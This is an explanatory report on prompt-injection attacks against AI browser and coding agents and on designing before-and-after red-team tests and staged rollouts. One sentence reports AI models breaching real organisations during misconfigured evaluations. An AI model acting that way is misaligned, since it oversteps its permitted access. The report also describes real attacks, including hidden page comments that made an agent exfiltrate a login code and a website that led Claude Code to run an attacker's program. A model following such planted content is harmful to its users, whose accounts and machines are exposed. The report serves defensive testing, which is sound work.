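Common Crawl doesn't contain private email, internal documents or most social media, where an attacker can choose the victim. The rate of 8 pages in a million therefore doesn't measure the risk to someone whose address the attacker knows, because the attacker can send them the planted text.

The phrase search would also miss disguised wording, text in images and many injections in other languages, so Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound. But a planted instruction doesn't necessarily reach a model. About half of the 15,387 cases were in response headers, technical information that a server sends with a page, and an agent that works from screenshots would not see them.

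A site can also show planted text only to AI agents. In July 2026, Willison described a demonstration by Ayush Paul, whose page showed its attack only to Claude's web-fetching tool, so an ordinary archive crawler would have saved a harmless page. Claude leaked the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic told Paul that it had already found the weakness internally, and it blocked the attack by stopping the tool from following links inside pages it had fetched.

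Real attackers have also begun to target particular systems. In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported the first case it had observed of text planted to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. Such a case can matter a great deal to the company that runs the reviewer, even though it barely affects a count of web pages.

### Perplexity's Comet

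Comet is a browser with a built-in agent, made by the AI search company Perplexity. In July 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a rival browser and was developing its own agent, found that Comet did not separate the user's request from the text of the page. *Agentic Browser Security* (Chaikin and Sahib) describes a demonstration in which a user asked Comet to summarize a Reddit page. A hidden comment on the page led the agent to collect the user's email address and a one-time login code and send both to the attacker, who could then take over the user's Perplexity account.

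Chaikin and Sahib do not describe Perplexity's own testing, so it's unclear whether the company had looked for this attack. Greshake and colleagues had already used the same general method in 2023, when they steered Bing Chat with text on a web page. Brave showed that the attack worked on a released product, which could read the user's logged-in accounts.

Perplexity introduced a fix two days after Brave's report, but Brave found it incomplete the next day. On August 13 the weakness appeared to be gone, and Brave published its findings a week later. Later testing showed that Perplexity still had not fully stopped this kind of attack.

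In October, Brave published a second finding, in which Comet read instructions from a screenshot. According to PPC Land's *comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*, the researchers used text too faint for people to see. Willison noted that Brave's post did not make clear whether the problem had been fixed.

### Atlas in its first days

OpenAI launched its Atlas browser on October 21, 2025. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote that the company had done extensive red-teaming, trained the model to ignore malicious instructions and added systems to detect attacks. He also called prompt injection an unsolved problem.

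Users posted successful attacks on ChatGPT Atlas within two days of its release (Nolan, 2025, *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks*). In one, the agent clicked a button on a web page that secretly replaced the contents of the user's clipboard with a malicious link. If the user later pasted the link into the browser, it could open a site that steals passwords. In another, a few words hidden in a Google Doc changed the agent's behaviour (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*).

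Neither these demonstrations nor OpenAI's launch statement gave a success rate, so the demonstrations can't show how well the red-teaming had worked overall. A test could easily miss the clipboard attack, because the harm occurs after the agent has finished, when the user pastes the link. A program that checked only the agent's messages and purchases would record the attack as a failure.

When Nolan asked for comment, OpenAI pointed to Stuckey's statement. It responded more fully in December, with the automated attacker and the retrained model. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, told Nolan that such red-teaming can catch obvious failures but does not set clear limits on what an agent may do or whose instructions it should follow.

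Brave's work on Comet may have made Atlas safer before its launch. Sahib writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations, though he doesn't specify which. He has an obvious interest in the claim, but it makes sense for companies to test their own browsers for a weakness found in a competitor's.

### Automatic approval in Claude Code

Anthropic tested automatic approval much more openly before making it the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans on August 14, 2026. It published results from outside attackers, a study of human reviewers and an analysis of real sessions, in addition to the 720 failed attacks on each of three Claude models.

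The 720 failures are weaker evidence for automatic approval than they first appear, because it had almost no otherwise successful attacks to stop. Trajectory Labs had optimized the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that they succeeded against the newer models only 0.09% of the time even with permission checks switched off. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about 2 successes in 2,160 attempts.

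On August 26, Rehberger published an attack on Claude Code running Opus 5 with automatic approval. A user asked for a summary of a website, and the agent ran the attacker's program on the user's computer. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*, reported a success rate of up to 80%. According to Хакер's *Исследователь обошел защиту Claude Code, попросив ИИ пересказать содержание сайта* (2026), Rehberger tried three versions five times each, so 80% means four successes in five runs. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 99%, but four successes are enough to establish that the attack was not a fluke.

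In Rehberger's attack, Claude downloaded some files and wrote its own code to read them, and running that code also started the attacker's program. The site did not tell Claude to do anything harmful. Willison agreed with a reader that this was not a classic prompt injection, since the model never followed a malicious instruction. A test set containing only planted instructions would not include such an attack, and a probe that looks for planted instructions would have little to find.

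In a few runs, Claude noticed the problem and tried to stop the program, but the action classifier blocked the attempt. A red team could find failures like this by continuing the test after the attack succeeds, to see whether the safeguards help or hinder recovery.

Anthropic closed Rehberger's report without treating what he found as a flaw. It told him that automatic approval was a convenience feature and did not guarantee protection against sophisticated attacks or attacks built from several harmless-looking steps. That fairly describes a classifier, but many users would expect more protection after reading the August announcement, which presented automatic approval as a defence against injection. On October 22, Anthropic announced that it would make the mode the default in most Claude apps.

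Rehberger recommends running such agents in an isolated environment with restricted network access. He had shown in Codex that a network allowlist can have gaps, so a developer would need to test those restrictions too.

### What only an open channel can show

A red team could have built all of these attacks in a sandbox if someone had thought of them, but after release many more people have the chance to think of them. The developer can also learn how people configure the product, in addition to seeing the real requests and websites that Anthropic hoped to learn from in its Chrome pilot. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts bypassed, which a red team that tested only the default settings would have missed.

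Figures from real use can also be misleading. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of these sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic approval. Both figures leave out any harm that the safety systems failed to flag. Users also chose their own approval mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

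Attacks that hide their traces are especially likely to be missing from these findings. In Rehberger's demonstration, the agent's decoding work continued normally while the attacker's program ran separately. In one version, that program started a second agent with its own context, so a log of the first agent's conversation would not have shown what the second agent did.

The number of incidents a developer hears about depends on more than the number that occur:

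reported incidents = successful attacks × share noticed × share of those reported

If 200 attacks succeed, users notice 5% of them, and one in ten of those users tells the developer, the developer receives 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1 report. With slightly worse luck there would be none, and the product would appear to have a perfect record. A lack of reports is evidence of safety only if the developer has good reason to think people or monitors would have noticed an attack. Developers can check this by running harmless test attacks on their own accounts in the live product and counting how many the monitors catch.

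### From a field report to a permanent test

When someone reports a working attack, the developer first needs to save the content exactly as the agent received it, along with the user's request, the settings and the model version. The original may disappear. By January 2026, Khodayari and colleagues could no longer find about a third of the injections they had located in ordinary page elements. The sites may have removed them or stopped showing them to the researchers' browser.

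The developer can then recreate the attack in a sandbox with invented private data and run it several times against the unrepaired product. If the attack doesn't work, the sandbox copy is missing something, and passing the test after a repair would prove nothing. The test should check for the harm itself, such as a stolen code or a running program, because the next attacker may use different wording or no instruction.

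After a repair, testers should repeat the original attack and also try variants that change its wording, location and format, including images if the agent can read them. Perplexity's incomplete fixes show that repeating the original attack is not enough. Testers should keep some of the variants hidden from the people making the repair.

Anthropic did this with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, while preparing automatic approval. Apollo supplied attacks that had got past the classifier, Anthropic improved it, and Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

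Catching half of the 12% of attacks that the old classifier missed gains 6 percentage points, but losing 2% of the 88% that it caught cancels about 1.8 of those points. (These figures are approximate because they mix results from slightly different sets.) A developer therefore has to keep testing the attacks that the product already stops, as well as new ones.

Some reported attacks have no complete fix. Håkon Måløy found that hidden instructions in a document could make Microsoft's Copilot for Word copy them into new documents, which could spread them further. Willison reported in July 2026 that Microsoft still had no fix for the whole class of attack after having 144 days to respond. A test built from such an attack will keep failing, which gives the developer a reason to restrict the feature until a fix exists.

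## Building a before-and-after test from these cases

In every case above, the developer tested its agent in some way, but no developer published results for the same agent under the same attacks with the new channel first closed and then open. The table compares six releases. The last one removed a safeguard on channels that were already open, rather than opening a new one.

| Release | What the developer opened | Who got it | Who tested it | Results published with the release | What can be reversed |
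|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex internet access, June 2025 | Web access while the agent works | Any Codex user who switched it on | OpenAI, in May, with the network off | None (98% of injections ignored in the May test) | Users can switch it off or limit domains and request types |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Browser, terminal and connectors in one agent | ChatGPT subscribers, later Enterprise and Edu customers | OpenAI and several outside security organizations | Resistance of the model alone on four test sets, 67% to 99.5% | From February 2026, Lockdown Mode turned agent mode off |
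| Atlas, October 2025 | An agent inside the user's own browser | The public | OpenAI | No success rate | OpenAI replaced the model in December |
| Claude in Chrome, August 2025 to August 2026 | Web pages, with the user's logins | 1,000 subscribers, then all paid plans | Anthropic, with attacks from professional red-teamers in 2026 | Success rates with and without safeguards, three times | Users can return to manual approval; companies can limit the domains |
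| Sign-in for ChatGPT Work, August 2026 | Websites that need a login | Plus and Pro subscribers | OpenAI | No success rate | Users decide whether to sign in |
| Automatic approval in Claude Code, August 2026 | No new channel; a classifier replaces the user's approval | New sessions on most individual and team plans | Anthropic, Trajectory Labs and Apollo Research | No successes in 720 attempts on each of three models | Users can choose manual approval |

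OpenAI tested Codex before giving it network access but published no comparable results afterwards. Anthropic published three sets of results for Claude in Chrome with the new channel open, but none for Claude without it. Attacks through older channels, such as uploaded files, would have provided a baseline for that comparison.

Customers make most of the decisions about closing a channel again. In a company workspace, an administrator turns on OpenAI's Lockdown Mode by creating a role, so the customer can close channels for its executives and leave them open for everyone else. Anthropic lets administrators on Enterprise plans restrict Claude in Chrome to approved domains. Neither vendor's announcement includes an attack result that would lead the vendor to close the channel itself.

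### Official guidance on retesting

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) requires developers and the organizations that run their systems to carry out threat modelling for the risks that arise when they add or update a setting or configuration option. The code is voluntary, but it words this rule as a requirement ("shall") rather than a recommendation ("should"). A switch that gives an agent internet access is such an option, so the rule applies when a team opens that input channel. But threat modelling means working out who might attack the system and how, and a team can do that without attacking anything.

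The code requires security testing before release, but it only recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version of the model and test its security again. It does not define a major update, so a developer could call a new mailbox connector a minor one. The code also recommends independent security testers and the ability to restore a known good state after an attack. In December 2025, ETSI, a European standards organization, repeated the rule on new settings word for word in its standard EN 304 223.

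*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) deals with agents specifically. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and security agencies from the US, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies recommend evaluating an agent under changes in its tools, model and access to resources, with web search as an example. They also recommend widening an agent's access and autonomy in phases, and using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand them or roll them back.

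One of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios shows the risk of checking only once. An organization reviews a procurement agent's permissions when it deploys the agent and never again. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The agencies also advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out many of the mailboxes that people have already connected to agents.

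In the US, NIST (2025) has a project on control overlays, which are sets of security measures adapted to a particular kind of system. The project covers single agents and groups of agents. CAISI, part of NIST, has published more practical lessons from its own tests, such as writing attacks for the specific system, repeating them and reporting the results for each malicious task separately.

The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025), part of a non-profit for software security, released a list of the ten main risks of agentic systems and also released FinBot, an application on which people can practise attacking and defending agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend OWASP's material for threat modelling, so a red team could use it to check its own list of attacks for gaps.

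Neither the UK code nor the joint guidance specifies how many attacks to run, how to compare the results or the highest acceptable attack success rate. The design below specifies all three. It combines the cases and the guidance, and is not a published standard.

### Four conditions for an email assistant

A hypothetical assistant writes and sends email for a company's employees. It can read shared documents, some of which outside contractors can edit. Its developer now wants it to read incoming mail, including mail from strangers.

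The red team prepares 200 scenarios. Each has an ordinary user task, a harmful goal and two pieces of planted text, one in a shared document and one in an email. Each scenario runs four times, with and without the safeguards while incoming mail is closed, and again while it is open, for 800 runs in total. Each run counts as one attempt, which succeeds if a program finds that the harm occurred.

| | Mail closed | Mail open | Added by the channel |
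|---|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | 4 of 200 (2%) | 48 of 200 (24%) | 22 points |
| With safeguards | 2 of 200 (1%) | 6 of 200 (3%) | 2 points |

The rates with mail closed are above zero because the text planted in the shared document still reaches the assistant. Planting text in both the document and the mail also lets the red team find attacks that need both channels.

The safeguards stop 42 of the 48 attacks that succeed without them when mail is open. But for an employee who receives the new feature with its safeguards on, the attack success rate still rises from 1% to 3%. The runs without safeguards show how much the product depends on them. If a later update weakened the safeguards, or a new attacker found a way around them, the rate could rise towards 24%.

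An adaptive attacker needs an equal chance to adapt to each condition. If the red team wrote its attacks against the unprotected assistant and replayed them against the protected one, the safeguards would look more effective than they are. The attacker should practise on separate scenarios, with the same number of tries for each condition, before the 200 counted runs begin.

### How much 200 attacks can establish

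Six successes in 200 runs give a rate of 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4% to 6.4%. A developer who reported only the 3% would hide that the true rate could be twice as high. With mail closed, the two successes give an interval of about 0.3% to 3.6%.

The 22-point increase without safeguards is far too large to be luck, with an interval of about 16 to 28 points. The 2-point increase with safeguards is less certain. If both attacks that worked with mail closed also worked with it open, then four other attacks worked only with mail open. If mail made no difference and changes in either direction were equally likely, the probability of all four changing in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁴, or one in eight. With a separate set of attacks for each condition, the developer would need nearly 800 per set to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 1% to 3%.

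A result of zero also has an upper limit. If no attack succeeds in *n* independent trials, the highest true rate that would still produce this result 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

which is close to 3/*n*. No successes in 200 attacks therefore leave room for a rate of up to 1.5%. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%, the developer needs about 3,000 attacks without a success. If one of them succeeds, the number needed rises to roughly 4,700.

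Repeating attacks on the same scenarios does not fully meet this requirement. A red team could reach 3,000 attempts by attacking 300 scenarios ten times each. But if each scenario either always breaks or never does, those attempts give only 300 independent results, and the upper limit is 1%. A test report should therefore give both the number of scenarios and the number of attempts.

These limits account only for luck. The success rate of CAISI's new attacks would have been far outside any interval around its first result. The developer can fairly claim a rate below 0.1% only for attackers like those in the test, with the same access and number of tries.

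### Ordinary tasks as a check

An agent can lower its attack success rate by doing less, as weaker models did on AgentDojo. In *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, Zhu and Yang (2026) therefore recommend judging an agent on its ordinary work and its risk together.

The email assistant should also perform 200 ordinary tasks in each condition, with no attacks planted. If it completes 184 without safeguards and 180 with them, the safeguards barely reduce how much work it gets done. If it completes only 110 with them, much of the drop from 48 successful attacks to 6 may come from mail it failed to process.

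Most of these tasks should require the assistant to read incoming mail, so that it cannot do well by leaving messages unopened. Some should include genuine requests from outsiders, such as a supplier asking for a corrected invoice. Running these tasks also shows how often the assistant does something harmful when no attacker is involved.

Near misses can still distinguish one version of an agent from another when a test is saturated. Zhu and Yang recorded how far an agent got through the sequence of tool calls an attack required. They used this measure to improve their attacks, which succeeded 77.1% of the time in AgentDojo's Slack environment, compared with 58.3% for the best earlier automated method. A developer could use the same record as an early warning. An assistant that finds the private file, attaches it to a message and stops before sending has come much closer to failure than one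 that ignores the planted text.

### Checking that the closed channel is closed

The comparison depends on the agent actually being closed to untrusted input in the "before" condition. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached real organizations during misconfigured evaluations. An "off" setting therefore needs to be tested before the attack runs begin.

A tester can put a unique, harmless marker in every planted email and search the model's full context for it after each run. With mail closed, the marker should never appear, but it could still get in through a notification preview, a calendar entry created from an invitation, a search index or the assistant's memory. To test outgoing connections, the tester should try to reach an outside server directly from the assistant's environment rather than only asking the model to connect, because the model's refusal could be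 mistaken for a working block.

Leaks make the new channel look safer than it is. If the planted email got through in 10% of the runs where mail was supposed to be closed, the rate in that condition without safeguards would rise from 2% to about 4.2% (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 24%), and the measured effect of the channel would fall from 22 points to 19.8. When mail is open, the same markers show whether a failed attack reached the model.

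### Changing one thing at a time

OpenAI extended Codex to a cheaper plan on the day it added internet access, and Anthropic widened access to Claude in Chrome on the same days that it reduced supervision. Simultaneous changes like these can obscure the effect of a new channel, and a change of model can obscure it even more.

Suppose the old model's attack success rate is 1% with mail closed and 6% with it open, and a new model's rate is 3% with mail open. Opening mail adds five points for the old model, and switching to the new model then removes three. A developer who released the new model and the mail feature together would see only the rise from 1% to 3% and conclude that mail adds two points. If an unrelated fault later forced the developer back to the old model with mail still open, the rate would double to 6%, and the developer would have had no warning of this from the earlier comparison.

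In a sandbox, the developer can test changes in combination, but each added change doubles the number of attacks needed. Testing two models with mail closed and open, and with safeguards off and on, creates eight conditions, which takes 1,600 attacks at 200 per condition. On the live product, it is simpler to change the model, the channel, the approval settings and the group of users on separate dates.

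The developer should release an urgent security fix at once, even out of turn, and rerun the four conditions afterwards. The UK government also recommends keeping a log of changes to system prompts and other model settings. Without such a log, a tester may not know that anything changed.

### Why a quiet pilot proves little

A pilot without incidents is easily mistaken for a successful test. Suppose a developer runs 20,000 sessions, one session in 10,000 contains an attack, and 3% of attacks succeed. The expected number of compromised sessions is

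20,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.03 = 0.06

There would be a 94% chance of no compromise. A much worse agent would often pass too. If half of all attacks succeeded, the expected number of compromises would be one, and the pilot would still have a 37% chance of ending without any. Even an agent that obeyed every attack would have a 14% chance of passing.

With a million sessions, the same 3% rate gives three expected compromises. The agent is no more vulnerable than in the pilot, but more people are using it. Anthropic kept its Chrome pilot at 1,000 users for three weeks. If each had used the extension once a day, they would have produced about 21,000 sessions, so finding no successful attacks would have provided very little evidence about the 11.2% rate Anthropic had measured beforehand.

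These calculations count all compromises, including any that monitors and users miss. The attack frequency is a guess, because attackers who learn of the new feature may start targeting it.

A pilot of this size is much better for measuring common events than rare ones. If safeguards wrongly interrupt 1% of sessions, 20,000 sessions produce about 200 interruptions, enough to estimate the rate and find the usual causes. The developer can also learn which settings people choose, how often they read confirmation requests and how much text from strangers enters the model's context. To learn how well the agent resists attacks, the red team has to run attacks itself.

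### Stages from a simulated mailbox to the default

The joint guidance recommends phased deployment but lets each organization define the phases. The schedule below applies that advice to the email assistant. "Serious harm" means sending private data to an outsider, deleting mail, or sending a message the user did not want. The numbers are examples and would differ for an agent that could do more or less damage.

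| Stage | Tests added | Old tests kept | Condition for moving on | Trigger for closing the channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated mailbox | Four conditions, adaptive attacker, innocent tasks | Attacks through shared documents | No serious harm in 300 new attacks; at most 5 points fewer innocent tasks completed than without safeguards | The sandbox contacts a real system |
| Staff | Harmless test attacks on volunteers' live accounts; a rehearsal of switching mail off | All simulated tests, after every change of model, prompt or tool | Monitors catch at least 9 in 10 test attacks; mail switches off within an hour | A test attack affects someone outside the test |
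| Small pilot of volunteers without sensitive mail | New attacks from an outside red team; counts of strangers' text reaching the model | Simulated tests and staff test attacks | No serious harm in 3,000 new attacks | One confirmed serious harm, or a rise in failed tool calls that nobody can explain |
| Opt-in for all users | Attacks on the settings users actually choose; rewards for outside reports | All earlier tests, plus one for each reported attack | A second outside team also finds no serious harm in 3,000 new attacks, with the product unchanged | A reported attack works repeatedly and the developer misses its deadline for a fix |
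| On by default | New attackers with each model release | All earlier tests, including saturated ones | None; the setting stays on while the limit holds | A new test exceeds the limit, or an attack has no fix |

The invented assistant, with 6 successful attacks in 200, would stay in the simulated mailbox if even one of the 6 involved serious harm. Moving beyond that stage requires 300 clean attacks, which correspond to an upper limit of about 1%. That limit is tolerable for a few members of staff who know they are taking part in a test. The requirement rises to 3,000 before the feature reaches people who haven't been warned.

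The developer also has to limit how many times it retries the same condition. An assistant with a true 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of passing 300 attacks without a failure. If the developer runs the test ten times, making small changes that don't help, the chance of at least one clean result rises to about 40%. The developer should therefore use new scenarios in every round and report all the rounds, including those the assistant failed.

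Saturated tests stay in the schedule only to catch old weaknesses that return after an update, and they no longer count as evidence for moving on.

The trigger based on failed tool calls comes from David C, an NCSC technical director, who points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so a series of failed calls may reveal one early. Most failed calls have innocent causes, so the developer needs the normal rate from the staff stage to recognize a rise. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. An automatic rule can close the channel at night or during a launch, when a person might hesitate.

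Planted text can still have effects after mail is switched off, because the assistant may have saved it to memory, copied it into a shared document or scheduled a task because of it. To return to a known good state, the developer has to remove or quarantine what the assistant stored while mail was on, cancel scheduled tasks and end active logins. The staff-stage rehearsal should include these steps, then repeat the marker search that verified the closed condition before the test.

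### Who sets the limit

A critic could object, with some justification, that a limit such as 0.1% is arbitrary and that the company choosing it wants to release the product. The statistics don't make 0.1% safe and 0.2% unsafe, and OpenAI alone decides when a feature loses its "Elevated Risk" label.

The choice of limit is less arbitrary if the developer starts from the harm it is prepared to accept. Suppose it expects ten million sessions a year and an attack in one of every 10,000, or 1,000 attacks. At a success rate of 3%, about 30 sessions a year would be compromised, and at 0.1%, about one. People can still disagree about whether one stolen mailbox a year is acceptable, but they can picture that consequence. If the pilot shows that attacks are ten times as common, the developer has to lower the limit to 0.01% or accept ten compromises a year. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would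 take about 30,000 attacks without a single success, which may be a good reason to block the harmful action instead.

A limit also restrains developers most if they publish it before they have the results. Anthropic did not do this when it widened access to Claude in Chrome in November 2025. The published limit should carry a date and specify the attackers, their access to the system, the number of tries and the harms that count, so that a developer can't meet it by hiring a weaker red team.

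Publishing a limit in advance doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Independent testers, which the UK government recommends, would help if they could choose the scenarios, judge the results and publish them without the developer's approval, though the developer would usually still pay them and could still choose whom to hire. Letting someone who isn't responsible for the launch close the channel would reduce the pressure further. Even if the limit is imperfect, each of these arrangements makes it harder to change it quietly after a bad result.

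For some uses, no limit on the success rate will be low enough. David C expects that prompt injection may never be fully preventable and advises against using a language model where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He favours restrictions that software enforces whatever the model does. He cites a principle from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have only a party's privileges while it processes that party's text. An email assistant built this way could summarize a stranger's message, but it could not open private files or send mail while that message was in its context.
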